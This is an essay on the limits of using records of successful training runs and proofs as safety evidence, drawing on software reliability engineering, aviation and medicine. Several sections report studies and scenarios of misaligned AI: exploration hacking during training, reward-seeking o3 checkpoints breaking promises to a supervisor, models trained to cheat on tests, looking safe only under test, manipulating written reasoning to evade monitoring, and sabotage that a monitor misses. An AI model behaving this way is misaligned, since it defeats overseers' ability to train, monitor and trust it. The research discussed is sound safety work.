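Grokking may not carry over to large language models, because the arithmetic networks saw the same few thousand examples over and over, whereas a language model sees most of its text only about once. But large models can also improve unexpectedly during training. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 1.9 billion parameters that, for its first trillion tokens, scored around 27% and 26% on two multiple-choice benchmarks where guessing gives 25%. Over the next 200 billion tokens, with the same mix of data,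 the scores rose to about 36% and 33%, and the team can't yet explain why. The model may have been improving all along, but the benchmarks were too hard to show it.

Benchmark scores can also drop suddenly. At one checkpoint of K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter model, a score for general knowledge and reasoning fell by about 28 percentage points and a mathematics score by about 15, without a spike in the loss. Both had recovered by the next checkpoint. A team that stopped training at the first checkpoint because the loss looked fine would have had a much worse model.

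Late changes are a problem for the debate sketch because it keeps training the agent during deployment. Evidence that the agent was honest when its reward went flat is only weak evidence that it is still honest a few months later. AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* points out that runs with identical architectures can reach very different solutions, and asks whether theory could at least detect that a model has reached a local minimum. It also asks for a learning rate at which debate training is guaranteed to reach an honest equilibrium, and reports no known earlier work on that question.

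### A system that affects the evidence

A network that learns division tables can't influence what its trainers see, but a sufficiently capable system might do so through exploration hacking, in which it holds back its best answers during training. The debate sketch has no good answer to this defeater. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* points out that a perfect reward wouldn't solve the problem, because even if every policy with the highest possible reward were safe, exploration hacking might keep training from reaching one.

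Averaging over more runs wouldn't cancel out a tendency of models to withhold answers. Hardware faults and unlucky seeds differ from run to run, but this tendency would come from what the models can do, so it could affect every run of a new generation in the same way.

Developers can reply that their models aren't capable of this yet, and that they would probably notice if a model tried, either from its written reasoning or from an earlier checkpoint that was less skilled at it. This is reasonable for a particular model if someone has measured the relevant abilities, but it gets weaker as models improve. It also creates a conflict between two premises of the argument from successful runs, because runs with weak models are safe from this kind of influence but don't resemble the next run very closely, while runs with models as capable as the next one could have the same problem.

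AISI suggests sampling many answers from a trusted model and treating the reward of the best one as the minimum that the trained model should be able to reach. This would catch a debater that scores below this minimum, but it wouldn't show whether training had missed strategies that only the stronger debater could find.

### What more reinforcement learning instils

The reward curve can mislead even when a model withholds nothing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied what they call reward-seeking, where a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model behave identically and get the same reward.

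To tell them apart, the team changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy uses the style its grader supposedly prefers more than the other copy does, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The team tested several checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preference more. The results changed much less across checkpoints when the documents gave two other authorities, such as users and the law, conflicting preferences.

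The next tests measured honesty. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so an ordinary test in which the model expects a grader to reward honesty would have shown an improvement.

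The method holds up fairly well. It gave a much larger gap for a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests (86 points, against 33 for the original model). A second cheating model showed a much smaller gap, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's blog post, says fits Redwood's view that this model had picked up the habit less strongly. But the main result comes from a single run of a single model, and the trend varied from test to test. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this result on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Both results may be right, since the two models had different training, and that is a reason not to assume that the next run will instil what the last one did.

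A trait can spread during training without much effect on the reward. Suppose a model guesses what the grader wants in half of its answers, and that these answers are right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to how often they are right, the ratio of grader-guessing answers to others grows by a factor of 1.2 per round. After ten rounds, grader-guessing answers make up 86% of the total, but accuracy has risen only from 55% to 58.6%. That rise alone doesn't show that the model now works differently.

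*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this kind of reasoning on a real model with the Price equation, which biologists use to work out how natural selection changes the average of a trait:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\operatorname{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is the trait and $w$ is how strongly selection favours its carrier. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is change in the trait as it passes on. The paper tracked features inside a language model while it learned school mathematics. Whether a feature went up or down depended on whether it initially correlated with reward, though the size and timing of the change varied. In one experiment, the features levelled off early while accuracy kept rising, so the reward curve was a poor guide to when the model's internals were changing.

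Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that with the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if a developer spreads the same training over 100 environments instead of ten, a trick that works in only one environment gets a tenth of the practice, while working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety made reward-seeking dominant by the end even when it was very rare at the start.

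Varied training is the usual way to make a system behave well in new situations, so a developer might add environments to make training more like deployment and strengthen reward-seeking as a side effect. This prediction still needs testing on large models, and variety may well do more good than harm overall, but the basic problem also appears in small experiments. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* set up four controlled environments in which models could learn hidden shortcuts, such as looking safe only when a situation resembled a test. In some cases the ordinary performance score held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common.

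Reward-seeking is a bigger problem for the safety case's claim that errors stay rare in deployment than for the debate theorem, which already assumes that debaters maximise their payoff. If an agent is honest because it expects a judge to reward honesty, it may behave differently on work it believes no judge will see. A developer would have to vary what the agent believes about its grader to find out, because its training rewards would be the same either way.

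## How much a record of successes can prove

Suppose a developer has a fair sample of past runs, the next run will resemble them, and the model doesn't distort the evidence. The argument from successful runs then depends only on its fifth premise, that there are enough runs for the required confidence. Engineers who assess aircraft and nuclear plants have worked on this problem for decades and found that a record without failures proves less than one might expect.

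### The bound from a clean record

If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ good runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A method that fails half the time has only a 0.1% chance of ten good runs, so ten good runs are strong evidence against such a high failure rate. The usual convention is to reject every rate that would produce the clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is

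$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A method that succeeds in all ten of its runs could still fail about a quarter of the time, which is the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence. For the six K2-Horizon models, all of which finished, the limit is 39%. Showing that a method fails at most once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in that many runs would raise the limit by more than half.

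The 95% is not the probability that the true failure rate is below the limit. A method that fails 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding in all ten runs. If twenty teams each try such a method, at least one will probably have a perfect record.

The size of $n$ also depends on what the claim is about. The convergence claim in the debate safety case is about training runs, and a company might have a few dozen of those. The claim about the agent's error rate is about answers, and one trained model can produce millions. The limit also assumes that the checks catch every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to about $6/n$, and if they catch none, there is no limit.

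Civil aviation requires catastrophic failures of critical equipment to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Showing this by the same rule takes three billion flight hours without such a failure, which a thousand aircraft flying continuously would take about 342 years to accumulate.

### Attempts to shorten the testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA, examines shortcuts for testing reliability, starting with running many copies of the software at once. If the probability of failure is one in a billion per ten-hour flight, even 10,000 copies would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

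Another shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The most promising idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and they fail independently, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But testing can't establish that they fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and anyone who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate over 300 times too low.

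John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle. Go programs are a recent example. Switching KataGo to a different type of network did not stop new adversaries from beating it.

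Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it on the evidence. For an observer with no prior opinion who has seen $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of a further $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million.

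They also considered a development method that has always worked before, a case close to the argument from successful runs. After $n$ successes in $n$ attempts, the chance that the next succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 92% after ten successes and 95% after twenty. They thought even these figures were probably optimistic, because new products differ from old ones and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

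Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available. They reject the common reading of the 1993 paper, that the limit is fixed at a figure such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Cheap computers, for example, have made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct.

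### Adding a reason to the record

If testing can't supply enough confidence, the rest has to come from prior knowledge, such as a proof, an understood mechanism or a design simple enough to check. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then derives the worst conclusion compatible with them.

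In the simplest case, the assessor states one number, the probability $P_0$ that the system has no dangerous fault and will never fail. If it does have a fault, it fails with some unknown probability $q$ each time it has to act. After $T$ successes, the chance of $F$ more is

$$\frac{P_0+(1-P_0)(1-q)^{T+F}}{P_0+(1-P_0)(1-q)^{T}}$$

and the method uses whichever $q$ makes this lowest. Take $P_0=0.9$, 1,000 past successes and 5,000 future uses. The worst $q$ is about one failure in 2,700 uses. A system that failed much more often would probably have failed already, and one that failed much less often would be less of a danger. With this $q$, the chance of 5,000 more successes is 94%.

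Most of that confidence was there before the test, which raised it from 90% to 94%. The same test would raise a prior confidence of 50% to 65%, and would leave a prior of zero at zero. So the record helps, but it can't replace the reason for believing that the system is sound.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses the same method to show how much a good reason to expect safety reduces the driving needed to test self-driving cars. It would take 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a type of car is as safe as the average American driver. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than that, 69 million miles are enough. That is a quarter of the driving, but somebody has to justify the very strong prior belief.

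A proof doesn't remove all doubt either. Littlewood and Strigini point out that it may contain a mistake, as the first version of the debate theorem did, and that it describes a model of the system and its surroundings. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a simple formula for the effect of such doubts. If an argument for a failure probability of at most $q_L$ is correct with probability $p_L$, and the failure probability is otherwise at most $q_H$, the chance of an accident at the next use is at most

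$$p_L\,q_L+(1-p_L)\,q_H$$

Suppose the assessors are 99% sure of the argument for a failure rate of one in a billion, and expect a rate of at most one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. Their overall estimate is then about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the 1% doubt. A stronger theorem with a failure rate of one in a trillion would hardly change this estimate, but halving the doubt would halve it.

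### Training runs are not independent trials

All these calculations, except the one for joint failures, treat the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined an assessor who thinks the tests are probably independent but sees a 5% chance that successes cluster. As the record of tests without failure grows, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first, then falls towards zero.

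This is more reasonable than it sounds, because a very long clean record suggests that the tests are too much alike. A good system with a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing each independent test has only a 0.7% chance of passing 100,000 in a row. A bad system with a 1% chance of failing each test has a 99% chance of passing them all if the tests are so alike that it passes either all of them or none. The collapse to zero can't happen if there is some chance that the system has no fault at all, because a faultless system passes every test and a clean record never counts against that possibility.

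Training runs are often not independent. Runs in one company share code, data, settings and often a starting model, and K2-Horizon's restarts from the same checkpoint often failed in the same way. Suppose 100 runs all succeed, but they fall into ten groups of ten, and the runs in each group always succeed or fail together. They provide only as much evidence as ten independent runs, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 26% instead of 3%. New random seeds don't solve this if the likely cause of failure is something all the runs share, such as a judge who prefers fluent answers to true ones.

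Conditions also change between runs, which limits how much confidence can be gained from more runs under the old conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers self-driving vehicles that move to a new area where difficult situations are somewhat rarer. With 200 clean scenarios from the new area, the assessor's worst-case confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raises it to only about 89.9%, and the gain levels off. The ceiling depends on the assessor's prior beliefs, including how sure they are that the new area is no worse.

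### The X-15's adaptive controller

Long before neural networks became common, engineers relied on an unproven learning system in the X-15, an American rocket plane that first flew in 1959 and reached the edge of space. Its control surfaces worked well in thick air and hardly at all in thin air, so no fixed setting of the controller's gain (how strongly it responds to an error) suited a whole flight.

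The third X-15 therefore had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted its own gain in flight. It raised the gain until the control surfaces started to oscillate slightly, a sign that instability was near, and then lowered it again. Nobody had proved this was stable, but the airplane came back from its first 64 flights. By the rule above, that record put the upper limit on the loss rate at 4.6% per flight.

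On 15 November 1967, during flight 65, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls and the airplane drifted off its heading. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a later NASA analysis, it went out of control at 230,000 feet and close to five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, recovered from a spin at about 120,000 feet. The MH-96 then began to oscillate, which kept it from lowering the gain as the air got thicker. The airplane pitched up and down more and more violently until it broke up, killing Adams.

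The controller was only one of several causes, since Adams had probably misread an instrument or become disoriented. But the controller's clean record had little bearing on the conditions that day, because none of the 64 earlier flights had included a recovery from a spin at five times the speed of sound.

Four decades later, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, reproduced the controller's behaviour on that flight in simulation, using a detailed model of the MH-96 and the airplane's motion. They then designed an adaptive controller with a stability proof. Some later work claims that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have landed safely with modern adaptive control. That claim also relies on simulation, and the engineers knew which accident they had to prevent. But the proof makes the claim more credible than another 64 successful flights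 would, as long as the real airplane behaves like the model.

### Controllers with a proof that failed anyway

Around 1980, several researchers proved that certain adaptive controllers are stable. They assumed that the equations had the right form and that only the constants were unknown. Real machines always have some behaviour that the equations omit, such as a slight delay in a motor. Engineers call this unmodelled dynamics. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed that it can make these controllers unstable.

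Rohrs and colleagues showed that certain inputs, or a small persistent disturbance, can make an adaptive controller raise its gain without limit. In their best-known example, the controller's designer accounts for a system that takes about a second to respond but leaves out a much faster part with a lag of roughly a tenth of a second. Simple feedback would be stable at any gain without the fast part, but with it the feedback becomes unstable once the gain exceeds about 17.

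A simplified controller for the same system shows how this happens. It is meant to keep the output $y$ at zero, and it raises its gain $k$ at a rate of $y^2$, so it stops adapting once the error is gone. This rule is provably stable if the model is exact and nothing disturbs the system. Suppose, however, that a constant disturbance would hold the output at 1 without control. The output then settles near $1/(1+2k)$, which is never zero, so the gain never stops rising. The error is 0.14 after a minute and 0.04 after an hour. After about two hours, the gain passes 17 and the system starts to oscillate out of control.

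Anyone watching the error would have seen two hours of steady improvement. One remedy is to stop adapting when the error is small. With a threshold of 0.1, the gain stops at 4.5 and the system stays stable, but the error remains at 0.1.

The result was controversial. When Rohrs and colleagues published a journal version in 1985, the editor noted that it had caused years of discussion and added a commentary by Karl Åström, a leading control theorist. The example later became a standard test for new adaptive controllers. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, a much later MIT thesis, still describes guaranteeing practically meaningful stability margins as a long-standing open problem, and offers a solution for one class of linear systems.

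The original theorems were correct, but people mistakenly expected them to apply to machines that didn't meet their assumptions. People could make the same mistake with the debate theorem if real arguments are less stable than it requires.

### What regulators accept

Regulators have had to decide what to accept when testing can't demonstrate the required reliability. For ordinary flight software, Western aviation authorities require evidence of good development practices but not failure statistics. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that this replaces an unprovable requirement with an insufficient one. Britain's nuclear regulator also wants independent checks, including statistical testing. Its guidelines at the time didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so other layers of protection had to provide any further reliability needed.

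Learned components are harder still, because their behaviour comes from data and many established software checks don't apply. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses this with what it calls learning assurance. Under EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), an applicant must analyse whether training is stable, meaning that small changes to the data, the random starting parameters or the settings still lead to a similar model. The applicant must also state bounds on how well the model will generalise to new data and check them on a separate test set.

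These requirements call for evidence of how much runs vary, but not for a convergence theorem. The guidance also assumes the model stays frozen after approval, whereas the debate sketch relies on further training during deployment.

Binding rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026.

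IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, gives statistics a larger role. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. For a system that acts only on demand, the strictest level requires less than one failure in 10,000 demands, and demonstrating this takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. The standard also recommends development practices for each level, but Littlewood and Strigini found in 2011 that its users still disagreed about what following those practices shows.

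A manufacturer can also use a record of successful runs to argue under IEC 61508 that a component is "proven in use", if certain conditions are met. The component needs a clearly limited function and a documented history in the same configuration. Its earlier use has to match the new use closely, and there must have been a reliable way to detect and report failures. If something differs, the manufacturer has to show through analysis and testing that the difference doesn't matter.

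A research agent trained by debate would have trouble meeting any of these conditions. Its function is open-ended, continued training keeps changing its configuration, and its next project may be unlike anything it has done before. The most important failure is sabotage that the overseers don't notice, which no failure log would contain.

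## Views on what may take the place of a guarantee

The research agent in the debate sketch has neither a convergence guarantee nor a record that would satisfy a regulator, and researchers disagree about what its developer should have to show instead. Some want a proof about the system's behaviour. Others would accept careful experiments, an explanation of why training works, or a mix of partial proofs and evidence about the training run.

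### Proofs and quantified bounds

Aircraft makers and nuclear operators have to show that their systems are safe before anyone relies on them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of powerful AI should have to do the same, and that tests alone can't show that a system is safe. For example, testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

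"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. For a machine that makes DNA, the specification might be that it never produces anything on a list of known pathogens. The guarantee concerns what the system does, so it wouldn't depend on how the developers trained it or whether training converged.

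Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and call proof the only path to guaranteed control. Even a superintelligent system can't prove something false, and a simple program can check a proof no matter who wrote it. They propose that AI should discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with a safety proof attached, and that hardware should run nothing else. People would keep control of the specification. Most deployed systems would not be neural networks, which are too messy inside to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes outlawing artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as the law already does with drugs that lack them.

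In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy argues that a proof reduces the question of safety to whether its assumptions hold, which is much better than relying on a chain of informal steps, any of which may contain an unnoticed error. Somebody then has to check those assumptions in the real system, because the proof offers no protection if they are false. For example, a provably secure login doesn't protect a user whose password is a birthday. Kosoy also doubts that anyone can predict from data alone how a new kind of system will behave.

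In one of Kosoy's examples, one button leads to a permanently good state, another leads to a permanently bad one, and the learner can't tell which is which. Whatever rule it follows, it does badly in one of the two possible worlds, and it discovers a wrong choice too late to correct it. Standard guarantees for reinforcement learning therefore assume that the learner can recover from every mistake, which is an awkward assumption in a safety argument.

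Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the verification did not cover the parachute or the weather. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Similarly, a correct proof about a DNA machine does not show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof.

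Errors in the world model also limit how much confidence a proof can support. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof that covers $n$ steps supports a confidence of only $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, a flawless proof covering a thousand steps supports only about 37% confidence.

They reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A cautious model can include everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the proof must then cover all of it. Omohundro adds, in the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems with verification in mind. Another commenter objects that one can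 prove a program has no bugs of a certain type, but proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server would require describing everyone else's servers.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older worry from Ben Goertzel that a proof based on today's physics might no longer hold when physicists revise their theories. This is probably the smaller problem, since known physics works very well under ordinary conditions. Working out from physics what a virus does to a human body is much harder. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation of a single, unusually simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life.

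The reply is good for narrow machines but weak for the research agent in the debate sketch. That agent produces research results that people will read and act on, and nobody has a mathematical definition of subtle sabotage.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach since 2024. Its programme originally aimed to show frontier AI working in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In May 2026 the programme's director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now builds general verification tools and applies them to cybersecurity first. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that verified software of this kind is welcome but cannot substitute for work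 on AI safety.

### Careful experiment

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won the Test of Time award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in the acceptance speech, because it had many tricks that worked and few explanations of why they worked.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and airplanes before aerodynamics. Waiting for theory can also delay progress. Because neural networks had no convergence guarantees, researchers abandoned them for over ten years in favour of convex methods with proofs, even though neural networks already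 worked well.

This is the best historical case for trusting experience over guarantees, and the later success of Adam and PPO fits it. But the list includes only technologies that turned out well and leaves out some where theory came first. Physicists understood the chain reaction before they built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, and they could hardly have found a safe design by trial and error.

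The inventors on LeCun's list could also recover from failures, or at least society tolerated the failures. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. With modern engineering, the figure is below 0.4% per decade. They attribute the improvement to better theory, though better materials must have helped too. If an AI system quietly corrupted its own safety research, its builders might not get a second attempt.

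*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post about the exchange, compares alchemy to cryptography before cryptography had a theory. Early cryptography is a closer precedent for debate training than steam engines are, because opponents try to break ciphers. Many people considered the Vigenère cipher unbreakable for about three centuries, until 1863, when Friedrich Kasiski published a general method for breaking it.

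Companies that take the experimental view answer that they can keep the failures small. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science and says the company learns from "iterative deployment", releasing gradually stronger systems and using each to learn how to make the next one safe. Anthropic's 2023 statement of core views also called for an empirical approach, partly because some problems may appear only in very capable models. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that OpenAI's statement subtly shifts the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage thought the statement favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

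In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (September 2026) gives a much more worried version of the experimental view. Pachocki writes that large training runs are fundamentally experiments and that their results sometimes surprise the people who run them. There is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and Pachocki doubts that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Being able to test alignment methods is therefore arguably even more important than the methods themselves.

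The company does this mainly by reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. This method is getting less reliable, because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything. Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. LeCun's comparison with telescope making gave no such reason to slow down, because a telescope maker can always see whether the telescope works.

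### Explanations that predict

Rahimi and Recht asked for more rigour, but not for convergence theorems. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that "math for math's sake won't help" and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could learn from. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht wrote that rigour mainly means better experiments, like those physicists run to isolate one effect at a time. They called "because it worked" a justification of last resort.

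The addendum also corrects one of the speech's examples of unstable training. A change in how the software rounded numbers had turned Adam's $\beta_2$ from 0.999 into 1, so the running average of squared slopes stayed at zero and Adam divided by it. The failure had seemed mysterious until a colleague found this cause, which also made it possible to tell which other runs would fail. A few months later, Rahimi and several colleagues recommended removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see which ones matter, according to the news story *Google AI Expert*. The experiments that traced PPO's advantage to minor details of its code used much the same method.

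Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, think that a full theory, which they call learning mechanics, is now emerging from such work. It would resemble the physics of gases, which predicts pressure and temperature without following every molecule. Researchers already know a network's architecture, its data and the rule that updates it, and they can record every number inside it, so Simon, Kunin and colleagues think the obstacle is complexity, not missing information. Central flows are a good example of what they want because they make testable predictions.

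Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will give safety work rigorous foundations and help regulators, who can hardly regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. But they prefer accurate predictions about typical behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case, and they expect the theory to break down in small or artificial examples. This choice is sensible for a science of training but leaves a large gap for safety, because an agent that falsifies one result in a thousand would barely affect any average. They answer that the theory can support mechanistic interpretability, the study of what particular parts of a network compute, which might find such behaviour directly.

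### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, is looking for explanations that also cover rare failures. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed what they call heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating things as independent until somebody points out a connection.

Suppose an agent attempts sabotage in one task in 1,000, and its monitor misses one attempt in 1,000. Without further information, the estimate for undetected sabotage is one task in a million. If somebody shows that the monitor is a copy of the agent and misses exactly the attempts the agent makes, the estimate rises to one in 1,000. A proof would have to rule out every such connection in advance. A heuristic argument includes only the connections people have found, so it is easier to produce, but a later argument can overturn it.

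Such an estimate is attractive for safety because researchers could derive it from the network's structure without waiting for a failure. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested related ideas in 2024 by estimating the probability that small language models would produce outputs too rare to show up in ordinary sampling. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity, the method closer to ARC's programme, worked better than plain sampling, and searching for inputs that trigger the rare output worked better still.

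ARC's programme also depends on unlikely patterns having reasons that people can find. One of its conjectures makes this precise for random reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits without losing information. In a circuit that scrambles 30 bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and by chance about a thousand of them should produce an output that also ends in ten zeros. The odds of none doing so by chance are roughly one in $10^{445}$. The conjecture, stated for circuits of every size, is that whenever a circuit has no such input, there is a short explanation that a fast program can use to distinguish the circuit from nearly all random ones. UK AISI listed the conjecture among the open problems in its 2025 agenda.

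The accuracy of a heuristic estimate depends on how thorough the search for connections is, and a capable model might have connections that nobody finds. ARC's answer is to look for an explanation of why the model behaves well in training and to raise an alarm whenever it behaves well for some other reason, but nobody can yet do this for a large network.

### The Russo–Williamson thesis

The debate over whether a good record needs an explanation is much older in medicine. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence both that the cause and effect are correlated and that some mechanism links them.

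A standard example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who in 1847 had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The monthly death rate among mothers fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many colleagues still rejected his explanation, partly because nobody yet knew about germs. Supporters of requiring a mechanism say the case shows how doctors actually judge evidence. Critics see it more as a warning, since the demand for a mechanism delayed a practice that saved lives.

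Jeremy Howick, one of the critics, also points out that plausible mechanisms have misled doctors. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats often come before sudden death. A trial found that 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Defenders such as Phyllis Illari reply that the thesis requires both kinds of evidence, so a mechanism without a successful trial was never enough. They add that evidence for a mechanism needn't include all its details.

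Applied to training, the thesis would require a record of good runs and an explanation of why they were good. This requirement seems right for a claim about the next, more capable model, but too strict for choosing an optimiser. The heart drugs are also a warning for debate training. They improved a measurement that usually correlates with survival, much as training improves a reward that is supposed to correlate with honesty.

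### Equilibrium proofs and evidence of convergence

UK AISI combines an equilibrium theorem with evidence about the training run because it thinks full verification may be too hard and experiments on current models too weak. People can check only tasks they understand, and alignment methods may work unusually well on those tasks.

Researchers can use the theorem to decide what to test. Experiments can't directly show that debate works on questions beyond human ability, but they can test the theorem's requirement that arguments be stable. Researchers can slightly change a few outputs of today's models and see whether the conclusion changes. UK AISI wants to choose experiments this way where it can, so that each one bears on an assumption that should still matter for stronger models.

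One objection is that the combination has the gaps of both its parts. UK AISI largely accepts this. It expects that linking converged training to an equilibrium will require some understanding of the network's internals, and notes that the usual convergence theorems need convexity. It is hopeful about singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour.

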